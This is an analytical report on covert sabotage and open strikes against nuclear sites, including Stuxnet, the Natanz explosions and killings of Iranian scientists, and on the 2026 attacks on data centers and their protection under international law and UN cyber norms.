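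In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggested in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Stuxnet could have been the cause. This centrifuge model often broke down anyway, but they thought the losses were too high for ordinary failures. The figure of 1,000 is inferred from the number of machines Iran removed, some of which may have failed for other reasons.

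Leaked Obama administration estimates put the delay from Stuxnet at 18 months to two years. But according to the Iran Times, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the growth of the centrifuge programme in 2010 without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Both could be partly right, since a plant can lose machines and still produce more uranium by running the others better.

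The institute also thought the loss might matter more than its size suggested, because Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 in routine operation, so losing another 1,000 would have left it with enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. But by late 2013 Iran had installed more than 15,000 at Natanz alone, so the shortage was evidently less severe than the institute thought, which makes a long delay less likely.

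Iran's response was muted, and it did not campaign for a condemnation as Iraq had after the raid on Osirak. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, notes that even this was unusually open for Iran, although the government seemed to play down the damage. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*.

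In January 2011, Russia's envoy to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, called for an investigation and warned that the Stuxnet worm could have caused another Chernobyl at Bushehr, the Iranian nuclear plant Russia had built.

### Explosions at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked much of a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran called it sabotage, and unnamed officials told reporters that Israel had planted a bomb. Israel did not claim responsibility. The hall held no nuclear material, so the explosion released no radioactive material. Iran then started building a replacement inside a nearby mountain.

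A blackout hit the underground enrichment plant on 11 April 2021. Early reports suggested that the saboteurs wanted to cut its electricity, but Albright told The Intercept (2021) that they were probably trying to destroy centrifuges. Engineers can restore power quickly, but centrifuges may break apart if they lose main and backup power at once.

Iran called the blackout "nuclear terrorism" and blamed Israel. Israeli media reported that Israel's intelligence service was responsible, and the United States denied any involvement. A European Union spokesman rejected attempts to undermine the nuclear talks in Vienna but did not blame Israel.

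### Killings of scientists

Iran blamed Israel for most of the killings below, and often the United States too.

| Date | Attack | Official reactions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi | The United States called Iran's accusation absurd |
| November 2010 | Bombs killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoon Abbasi | Iran blamed Israel and Western governments |
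| July 2011 | Gunmen killed Darioush Rezaeinejad | Iran's intelligence minister denied that he did nuclear work |
| January 2012 | A bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz | The United States denied involvement and condemned the violence |
| November 2020 | Attackers shot Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, reportedly with a remote-controlled gun | The EU called it a "criminal act"; Russia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also condemned it |
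| June 2025 | Israeli strikes killed at least 14 scientists, by an Israeli ambassador's count | Israel claimed responsibility; neither the Security Council nor the IAEA Board condemned it |

Western intelligence agencies believed Fakhrizadeh had run a secret weapons programme. The Security Council had sanctioned him and Abbasi in 2007, which may have made some governments less inclined to defend them. Abbasi survived the bomb in 2010 and later led Iran's nuclear agency, but Israel killed him in June 2025.

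The rules on nuclear installations do little for the people who work in them, apart from Grossi's five principles for Zaporizhzhia.

General international law is clearer on assassination in peacetime than in war. In peacetime, a government that sends agents to kill someone in another country violates that country's sovereignty and, almost always, the victim's right to life. In war, an army may not target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC's guidance generally treats weapons research as too indirect to count as taking part. Some experts the ICRC consulted thought there might be an exception for someone whose knowledge could decide a war, such as a scientist building the first atomic bombs.

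Israel could appeal to that exception for the killings of June 2025. But Grossi said there was no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, so these scientists' contribution to the war was still hypothetical. Applying the exception to what a scientist might do one day would also be dangerous, because it could then cover almost anyone with useful skills.

### Why covert attacks draw less condemnation

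Covert attackers can deny what they did. As at Zaporizhzhia, this also makes it easier for friendly governments to avoid blaming them. The EU, for example, condemned the killing of Fakhrizadeh but did not mention Israel.

Israel openly claimed the killings of June 2025, so they are a good test of whether deniability was the main obstacle to condemnation. If it was, the Security Council or the IAEA Board should have reacted more strongly than before, but neither condemned Israel. No campaign to condemn Stuxnet followed the detailed leaks of 2012 about the American and Israeli role, either.

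Denying an attack does not always protect the attacker either. Russia denied poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, but more than 20 governments expelled Russian diplomats. Britain had powerful allies and published its evidence, and the poison was a nerve agent, a type of weapon that already carried a strong stigma. Iran had none of these advantages when it complained about Fakhrizadeh.

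Another explanation is that covert attacks usually do little harm to outsiders. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers but damaged only equipment set up like that at Natanz. Rogozin's complaint fits this explanation because he was worried about a power reactor, not the centrifuges. Dias and colleagues think there is only a small chance that a cyberattack could cause a reactor meltdown, since plants have backup cooling systems.

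In December 2014, hackers stole reactor blueprints and employees' personal details from South Korea's nuclear power operator, but the government said they had not reached any control systems. The limited harm explains the weak reaction abroad better than official silence or an unknown culprit would, because South Korea publicly blamed North Korea.

But limited harm cannot be the whole answer. Israel's raid on Osirak released no radiation, and the Security Council still condemned it unanimously.

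Governments that are attacked may also prefer to keep quiet. Acknowledging an attack reveals that security failed, draws attention to the site and creates pressure to retaliate. Iran's response to Stuxnet fits this pattern, and so does its denial that Rezaeinejad had done nuclear work. After Fakhrizadeh was killed, however, Iran complained to the UN, and even the United Arab Emirates, which had recently established relations with Israel, condemned the killing. The Security Council still took no action.

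Silence and limited harm probably explain why Stuxnet caused so little debate. They explain the response to the killings less well, and there Iran's lack of powerful friends and the American veto seem to matter more. Whether an attack is covert or open also matters for stigma. Israel had to defend the bombing of Osirak in public, but it has never had to defend the killing of Fakhrizadeh.

### The rules for cyberattacks

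In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Dias and colleagues note that every UN member reaffirmed them in 2021. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or stops it serving the public, if the activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". Under others, states should protect their own critical infrastructure and help each other when someone attacks it.

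These norms are voluntary. The first norm also prohibits little that was previously allowed, because of its condition about international law. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) confirms that the norms do not "seek to limit or prohibit" otherwise lawful actions. The norms' main use is political, because they give a victim an agreed text to cite.

Governments have not agreed on a list of critical infrastructure. The term generally means systems whose failure would seriously disrupt a society, such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies, but the same UN report says that each state decides what to include. The Geneva talks on nuclear facilities failed partly over a similar question about what to cover. Letting each state decide avoids that dispute, but it gives other governments little reason to respect a doubtful choice. For instance, Iran could call Natanz critical infrastructure,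 and Israel could reply that the plant provides no service to the public.

Binding law restricts cyberattacks more than the voluntary norms do, even though no treaty deals specifically with cyberattacks on civilian nuclear sites. Chatham House, a London think tank, says a cyberattack that disabled another state's nuclear centrifuges would probably violate that state's sovereignty. Some governments and lawyers regard sovereignty as only a guiding principle, but Dias and colleagues find more support for treating it as a binding rule. Destroying machinery may also count as a use of force under the UN Charter.

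The treaties on nuclear terrorism and physical protection are less help because, as Mayhew points out, they focus on attackers who are not states.

The *Tallinn Manual* (2013) explains how existing law applies to cyber operations. International lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not binding, although many of its rules restate binding law. Rule 80 applies the ICRC's customary Rule 42 to cyberattacks, so an attacker must take "particular care" to avoid a disastrous release from a dam, dyke or nuclear power station. The rule also covers the computers that form an integral part of such a plant and support its operation.

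Suppose an army wants to reduce its enemy's electricity supply by using malware to take a nuclear plant off the grid. Under Rule 80, the army would have to make sure the reactor's cooling kept working. Most of the manual's experts thought "particular care" meant giving special weight to the danger of a meltdown. A minority thought the phrase added nothing to the ordinary duty to take precautions.

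Like Rule 42, Rule 80 is weaker than Article 56, which the experts agreed is not customary law. But they suggested that states could add electronic markings to a plant's computer systems, like the orange circles that may mark its buildings.

If someone attacked Natanz in peacetime with another worm like Stuxnet, the main rules would apply as follows:

| Rule | Is it binding? | Would it cover the attack? |
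|---|---|---|
| UN Charter ban on force | Yes | Probably, if the worm destroyed equipment |
| Respect for sovereignty | Yes, on the more widely held view | Probably |
| Article 56 of Protocol I | Only on its parties | No, it covers power stations in wartime |
| Rule 80 of the *Tallinn Manual* | The manual is not, but Rule 80 restates customary law | No, for the same reasons |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure | No | Only if others accept that Natanz is critical infrastructure |

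The India-Pakistan agreement is broader than any of the specific rules in the table, since it could cover a saboteur's bomb or a computer worm at an enrichment plant, even in peacetime.

### What the UN talks added, and whether they cover data centers

On 11 July 2025 a UN working group on cybersecurity finished five years of talks. Its final report expresses concern that data centres and cloud services are "increasingly vulnerable" to malicious cyber activity with widespread consequences. The report doesn't declare them critical infrastructure or add a norm to protect them. Proposals for new norms remained under discussion. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* describes the final text as significantly watered down.

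The working group also agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to the EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called there for legally binding agreements. The United States said such agreements were impossible while some members were attacking others, and wanted governments to implement the existing norms instead.

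Iran's delegate said that the United States and Israel had carried out "coordinated cyber and kinetic attacks" on Iranian targets, including data centers and AI infrastructure, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The delegate said that Iran had faced more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the war that began in February, and asked other states to condemn them.

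The American delegate, who had just said that states should not attack critical infrastructure, did not respond to Iran's specific allegations. He thanked the Iranian delegate for illustrating his point and added, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing." He admitted nothing, but his reply suggests that his government felt no obligation to explain itself.

According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Pakistan wanted a clearer commitment that critical infrastructure, especially healthcare, energy and water, would be "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict". Pakistan did not list data centers. The ICRC warned at the same meeting that technology companies often use similar infrastructure to serve civilians and armed forces, which exposes that infrastructure to attack in wartime. The forum's two thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026,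 according to Global Partners Digital (2026).

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). A 2022 European Union directive lists data center and cloud providers under its "sectors of high criticality". Because each state decides what is critical, Britain can claim the protection of the 2015 UN norm for its data centers.

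The norm's protection is limited to cyberattacks, so it does not apply to a drone or a missile. A British designation also cannot change whether a data center is a military objective under the law of war. The designation covers data centers as a class, so nobody has to identify the most important sites, but it does not distinguish a data center that stores hospital records from one that serves an army.

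### Does sabotage prevent open strikes or lead to them?

A government may feel less need to bomb a rival's nuclear programme if sabotage can slow it down. American officials reportedly hoped that Stuxnet would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Israel did not openly attack Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, about 15 years after Stuxnet. In the meantime, Iran and six powers negotiated a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment and strengthened inspections.

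This history fits the idea that sabotage relieves pressure for war, but other explanations fit at least as well. The United States opposed an Israeli strike for much of that period, and Israel had reason to fear retaliation. The agreement also reduced the need for an attack. Known killings of Iranian nuclear scientists stopped after January 2012 and resumed only in 2020, two years after the United States left the agreement.

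The later attacks had worse results. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and limited inspectors' access the next month. Two days after the Natanz blackout in April, it announced it would enrich to 60 percent. Its stock of 60 percent uranium later became one of the main arguments for bombing.

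In June 2021 someone attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran suggested that the saboteurs might have used the IAEA's surveillance cameras there, which the agency denied. Iran did not agree to new cameras until December. Covert sabotage can therefore damage inspections much as open bombing does, even if it destroys far less.

Sabotage was only part of the cause. Iran's parliament was considering its law before Fakhrizadeh died, and Iran had been breaking the limits of the 2015 agreement since 2019 in response to the American withdrawal. It had also built the underground plant at Fordow before anyone discovered Stuxnet. But the attacks of 2020 and 2021 made expansion easier to justify in Tehran, and the explosion at Natanz gave Iran a strong reason to move centrifuge assembly underground. Saboteurs would find an underground site harder to reach, so an attacker might think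 that only large bombs would work.

It is less clear that tolerating sabotage eroded the norm against bombing nuclear sites. If it had, Israel and the United States would probably have cited the earlier attacks as precedents or treated bombing as routine. In June 2025 they mainly argued that Iran's programme was an exceptional threat. A change is easier to see in the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, which Israel had never acknowledged before 2025 and then claimed openly. But the killings it claimed took place during an open war, so they don't show whether Israel would claim one in peacetime.

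Sabotage probably helped to postpone open strikes on Iran in the early 2010s, when negotiations followed it. It probably made them more likely after 2020, when Iran responded by enriching more uranium and cooperating less. Governments that want to use sabotage as a substitute for war therefore need to use the delay to reach a diplomatic settlement. Otherwise, the target has time to rebuild in a better-protected place.

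## What did the attacks on data centers in 2026 show about their legal protection?

The law of war gives a civilian data center the same protection as an office block. It can lose that protection if armed forces use it to help them fight, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they do. Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 without publicly showing that any army used them. By October, Ukraine was attacking Russian data centers, including one still under construction.

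### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. A third data center, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that struck nearby. Iran may have aimed at the Bahrain site and narrowly missed, or it may have been attacking something else, according to Just Security.

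Sources differ on the date of the strikes. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a Lawfare article, puts them on 2 March. The confusion may come from Amazon's first announcements, which cited connectivity and power problems. The company confirmed the drone strikes only later, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

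The strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which have separate buildings, power and cooling so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the Emirati region's three zones at once.

About 60 AWS services failed or were disrupted. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem among the customers that reported outages. Some affected companies had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know that their work ran through the region.

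A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

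### Iran's reasons and the attacks that followed

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iranian media also claimed that American forces used AI hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular sites. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, warn companies that work with the US military and disrupt daily life.

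On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure". The list named around 30 sites linked to companies such as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group. Iran later declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

Other attacks on data centers in 2026 included the following:

- **5 March, Tehran:** American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers, according to Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards.
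- **About a month after the first strikes, Dubai:** An attack damaged an Oracle data center, as the Modern War Institute reports.
- **21 July, Bahrain:** Iran said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there. CNBC could not verify this, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*.
- **8 October, Sasovo in Russia:** Ukrainian drones started a fire at a data center belonging to the technology company Yandex and shut it down temporarily. Nobody was hurt, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.
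- **14 October, Balakovo in Russia:** Ukrainian drones struck a large data center that the state-owned bank Sberbank was building, as The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reports.

Russia was also attacking data centers in Ukraine. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) describes data centers as the latest targets in both countries' air campaigns.

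Iran called the July attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of its Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state media report *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (Sputnik, 2026). But even if those strikes were illegal, they would not make an Amazon data center a military objective.

The October attacks come closer to what strategists fear, a state bombing a rival's computers to hold back its AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes them as apparently aimed at Russia's efforts to develop its own AI.

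### Were the buildings military objectives?

Customary law, which governs attacks by states outside Protocol I such as Iran, defines a military objective in the same way as the protocol.

A data center can qualify as a military objective through its current use or its purpose, meaning its future use. According to Just Security, Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make the company's data centers military objectives, because the particular building must be doing military work or be almost certain to do it. Processing intelligence for an army would count as military work, but storing personnel files on civilian park rangers would not.

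A data center's past work does not make it a lawful target either. Amazon has a data center in Indiana with 500,000 chips that helped build Claude, which American forces reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. The law professor Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that such a site could be a target if it was currently training a model used in military operations. A frontier training cluster could therefore be a military objective while it refined a model for choosing targets, and stop being one when it returned to commercial work.

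There is no public evidence that any armed forces used the Gulf sites. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, so the sites probably stored little of it. If they did any military work, it was more likely to be running AI than storing data, because nearby computers respond faster.

An attacker must determine whether a data center is a military target before striking it. On the prevailing view, if the attacker is in doubt, it must treat the building as civilian. The Pentagon now tells commanders to do this in its manual, although it denied in an earlier edition that customary law required it. Bombing a data center to find out what it does is therefore unlawful. If Iran had no good evidence that an army was using these sites, the strikes were probably illegal, even if it turns out that one was.

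The unfinished Sberbank data center had no current use, so only its purpose could make it a target. The law professor Michael Schmitt argues that attackers must assess each site separately and cannot treat it as a target just because it belongs to an important industry. According to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, he also rejects economic and psychological gains as military advantages. On this view, wanting to slow Russian AI in general would not justify the attack. Ukraine would need evidence that Russian forces were going to use that building. As with Osirak, the attacker would be acting on a forecast of how the site would be used, but a state that is already at war doesn't need a new justification under the UN Charter for each target.

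### One military customer among many

Suppose a data center has 1,000 racks of servers. An army uses 20 of them to select targets, and the other 980 serve banks, shops and a hospital.

The prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that a data center's building, servers and data are separate objects, which lawyers should assess individually. That approach could work for a cyberattack that disables only the army's servers, but it helps little with a drone strike, which is likely to start a fire that destroys the rest of the data center.

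An attacker must still ask whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the other 980 racks does not count as civilian harm because the racks are part of the target. They would count only injuries to people and damage to other buildings. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count damage to the civilian racks too, and must consider less destructive methods such as hacking the army's servers.

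The ICRC's view fits the purpose of the rule better, because under the American view the property of a data center's other customers loses almost all its legal weight once an army rents a few racks there. The disagreement matters because the United States and Israel reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran.

Moffet and Travers go further than the ICRC and suggest that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, since a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely on the *Tallinn Manual*'s discussion of cyberattacks, where the attacker often can target those servers alone. Someone who bombs the data center is still aiming at a particular military objective, so the harm to the other customers seems to be a question of proportionality.

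### If the army can move its work elsewhere

Cloud customers can often move their work to another site within hours. Just Security argues that destroying one data center still gives the attacker a definite military advantage, but that the advantage is small if the army using the center keeps copies of its data elsewhere. A small advantage can justify only a small amount of civilian harm.

Backups also reduce the harm to civilians, though in the Gulf they may help civilians less than they help the US military. The US military has computers on several continents, but Abuwasel points out that Gulf governments increasingly require public-sector data to stay in the country. Contractors that want government work must often store their data locally too. An attack might therefore interrupt an army's work for only a few hours but destroy a local company's records.

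An attacker could get around the backups by striking every site in the region at once. That would increase the military advantage, but it would also destroy the backups that civilians rely on.

### Lost services and lost data

The proportionality test counts deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, including indirect harm that the attacker could foresee. If a strike shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, their deaths would count. Inconvenience does not count, and lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service does if it causes no physical harm.

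Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who could not access their banking data. Most of the reported losses in the Gulf were of this kind. Under the test, an attacker could ignore such losses unless they led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The test may therefore give almost no weight to the most common harm from an attack on a data center, even when it affects millions of people.

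Moffet and Travers point out that data centers also run software for water supplies, desalination and electricity. Destroying one might violate the separate ban on attacking objects that civilians need to survive, such as food and drinking water. This argument is persuasive for a data center that controls a desalination plant, but the attacker would have to know about the connection, and cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers.

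Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies tell potential attackers what civilians would lose in a strike. An attacker with this information could not easily claim the harm was unforeseeable. The IAEA's updates on the power lines of nuclear plants have a similar effect.

The law is also unclear on whether data is an object. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) explains that neither Protocol I nor the statute of the International Criminal Court settles this. Protocol I defines a civilian object as any object that is not a military objective, which leaves open whether something intangible can be an object.

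Whether data counts as an object matters most for malicious software that erases data and leaves the machines intact. A drone strike destroys physical servers, so the ordinary rules apply either way. But the answer could still change how much of the harm from a drone strike counts legally, because a company can replace a server but not the only copy of its records.

### How the legal analyses compare

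| Question | Just Security | Moffet and Travers | Hickey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the Gulf strikes lawful? | No, unless armed forces used the sites or almost certainly would | Probably not, and they were likely war crimes | They do not say |
| Can a shared data center be a lawful target? | Yes | Perhaps, but an attack may be indiscriminate | Yes, if it meets the usual definition |
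| Who should separate military from civilian work? | States, where feasible | States, always | Companies, where feasible |

None of the three found public evidence that armed forces were using the Gulf sites, so they disagree mainly about how much to conclude from the facts. Just Security's caution seems right, because a war crime generally requires proof of what the attacker knew or intended, and Iran's commanders may have believed their own claims. Moffet and Travers are more careful about the strikes on Tehran, saying there is too little information to judge them.

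SMEX holds that data centers should never be lawful targets. But it also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets", which implies that they can under current law.

### The protection that data centers have now

No treaty gives data centers the kind of special protection that Article 56 gives nuclear power plants.

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations. A prototype was due for deployment in 2026. The emblem would make existing protection easier to see but would not extend it to ordinary data centers. Hickey and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem of shared data centers.

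The general rules still protect a data center with only civilian customers. Neither its economic value nor its owner's nationality makes it a lawful target. Tasnim's list has no legal effect because it names sites by company, not by what each building does.

Defenders have duties as well. They must take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, and Just Security describes three ways to do this with data centers:

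- **Using separate facilities:** South Korea has its own military data center, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data.
- **Isolating military work:** Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centers that it can deploy away from civilian ones.
- **Choosing the neighbours:** An army that must share a data center can avoid those that hold health or banking records.

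Moffet and Travers compare putting military and civilian computing in the same data center to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. But separating the two is often difficult. Israel has argued that commercial clouds offer computing power it could not get from its own data centers. Hickey and colleagues add that a company may be unable to separate military from civilian work when a government buys the same service as everyone else.

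Separation also makes the military site a clearer target. Microsoft reserves data centers in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon, while Amazon does not reveal where its equivalents are. Secrecy may protect those sites, but it leaves an enemy unsure which of the others are civilian. Civilians would be best protected if armed forces disclosed which data centers they do not use, but an enemy would have little reason to believe them without a way to check.

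### Who condemned the attacks?

The clearest objection to attacking data centers as such came from the campaign group SMEX, whose director, Mohamad Najem, called any strike on them "a strike against our civic spaces" and urged all sides to stop. No government seems to have condemned the Gulf strikes specifically as attacks on data centers. Iran was also hitting airports, hotels and oil facilities at the time, so governments that objected were objecting more broadly to the attacks on the Gulf states.

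In July, Iran complained at the UN cybersecurity forum about attacks on its own data centers. That same week, its Revolutionary Guards announced their cruise missile attack on Amazon.

Attackers have at least given reasons for their strikes. Iran said the Amazon sites supported its enemies' armed forces, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications that Russia and Ukraine have offered. These governments evidently find it useful to present data centers as military targets, but this is poor evidence of a norm specific to data centers, because they would probably do the same for a warehouse or a bridge.

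### Dispersing, burying and insuring data centers

Without a reliable rule against attacks, companies and governments have to limit the damage themselves. Amazon told customers to back up their data and move to other regions. Amazon's share price rose by about 3 percent after the first strikes, and analysts expected customers to pay for extra backup regions. If Iran hoped to hurt Amazon financially, the strikes may initially have had the opposite effect.

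The Gulf states have more to lose. The British operator Pure DC paused all its investments in the region after an attack damaged one of its sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering putting data centers underground. It also reports that OpenAI still has not signed a lease for its share of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, though the delay may have other causes.

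Insurance may not cover the losses. Abuwasel warns that ordinary property and business policies often exclude acts of war, and that special war cover is complicated and disputed. Cloud companies may also have to refund their customers. In 2017 Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when the war in Yemen closed Saudi airspace, finding that the company should have foreseen the disruption.

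Getting compensation from the attacker is even less likely. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables. A tribunal refused compensation in 1923, partly because the company had to carry messages for the Spanish government. Abuwasel concludes that claims over the Gulf strikes would probably fail too. The comparison is weaker if no army was using Amazon's sites, but Iran would be unlikely to pay either way.

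Military writers are starting to treat data centers as places that armed forces must defend. The Modern War Institute calls them "key terrain" and notes that most American and Chinese data centers are in their home countries, which deters all but the most aggressive attackers. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends that governments spread data centers out and treat them as critical infrastructure.

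Dispersal suits cloud services because copies of the same data can sit in several countries, but it is harder for frontier training clusters. A single training run could soon need a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city, and a site that large is difficult to hide or bury. Its owners would have to rely more on air defences and the threat of retaliation, or on a rule against attacking such sites that other states respected.

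## Without radiation, could attacks on data centers become stigmatized?

Attacks on data centers could become stigmatized without the threat of radiation, because governments already condemn attacks on hospitals and monuments, which release none. But a stigma that covers every data center looks unlikely while armed forces rely on commercial clouds.

The main reason for doubt is the spillover argument:

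1. States protect nuclear sites because an attack on one can spread radiation across borders.
2. An attack on a data center releases nothing comparable.
3. The reason for protecting nuclear sites therefore does not apply to data centers.

The claim about radiation is well supported. Zeith and Giorgou attribute the special protection of nuclear power plants to the grave risks that a release of radioactive material poses to civilians and the environment. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Grossi quoted a General Conference resolution warning of consequences "within and beyond the boundaries" of the attacked state (IAEA, *Update on Developments in Iran*, 2025). But if governments also have other reasons to condemn attacks on nuclear installations, some of those reasons might apply to data centers.

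### What could escape from each kind of site

Nuclear sites differ so much that radiation cannot be an equally good reason to protect all of them.

| Site | What an attack could release | Who would be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Running power reactor | A very large amount of radioactive material | People up to several hundred kilometres away |
| Spent-fuel pool | Long-lived radioactive material, if the pool loses its water and the fuel overheats | Possibly people over a wide area, depending on the fuel's age and how densely it is packed |
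| Research reactor in a city | Less radioactive material, but close to many people | Parts of the city |
| Enrichment plant | Uranium and toxic fluorine compounds | Mainly people inside or close to the plant |
| Reactor without fuel | No radioactive material | Only people hurt by the attack itself |
| Data center | Smoke from burning equipment, batteries and diesel | People in or near the building |

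Much of this comparison comes from *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (Grossi, 2025), a briefing given a week after Israel's attacks began. Grossi was most worried about the Bushehr plant, which holds thousands of kilograms of nuclear material. A direct hit could release a very large amount of radioactivity, and so could an attack that cut the plant's only two power lines and let the core melt. In the worst case, people up to several hundred kilometres away might have to evacuate, shelter indoors or take iodine tablets. An attack on the research reactor in Tehran could endanger large areas of the city. Grossi expected no radiological harm from Israel's strike on the unfinished reactor at Khondab, because the reactor contained no nuclear material.

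At Natanz, the bombing probably scattered uranium compounds inside the enrichment plant. These emit mainly alpha particles, which are dangerous if someone inhales or swallows the material, but breathing equipment can protect workers. Grossi was more concerned about poisoning. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, reacts with water to form toxic compounds.

None of this measurably affected people outside the sites. When the fighting stopped, the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) described localized radioactive and chemical releases inside the damaged sites, but no reported rise in radiation beyond them and no effect on neighbouring countries. After war resumed on 28 February 2026, the agency again found normal radiation levels in the countries bordering Iran, according to ANVS (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reported that radiation did not rise even after an incident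 killed a guard at Bushehr that April.

For people living nearby, bombing Natanz was more like bombing a chemical plant than another Chernobyl. If fear of radiation were the only reason for the norm against attacking nuclear installations, the norm would hardly cover enrichment plants and unfuelled reactors.

### Condemnation has not followed the danger

The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on the Osirak reactor, which had not yet started operating, but the IAEA Board did not discuss the destruction of two working research reactors in 1991. The attacks on Iran in 2025 caused contamination, though only inside the sites, and neither body condemned them.

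The events at Barakah and Bushehr in 2026 are a closer comparison, because both plants have working power reactors. The drone strike at Barakah in May left one reactor relying on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Radiation levels stayed normal, but the Security Council held an emergency meeting, described in the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*. The United States, France, Denmark, Panama and Pakistan were among those that condemned the attack, and Pakistan's delegate called the inviolability of civilian nuclear infrastructure "a well-established international norm".

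The Council had not condemned the near misses at Bushehr a few weeks earlier, though the danger there was at least similar. Politics probably explains much of the difference. The strikes near Bushehr took place during an American and Israeli bombing campaign, and the United States has a veto. At the Barakah meeting, the American representative blamed Iran. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Strongly Condemns Terrorist Drone Attacks Targeting Barakah Plant* (2026) says the drones came from Iraqi territory, and AFP reports that the Emirates blamed pro-Iran militants there. Russia and China used the meeting to criticize the earlier attacks on Iran.

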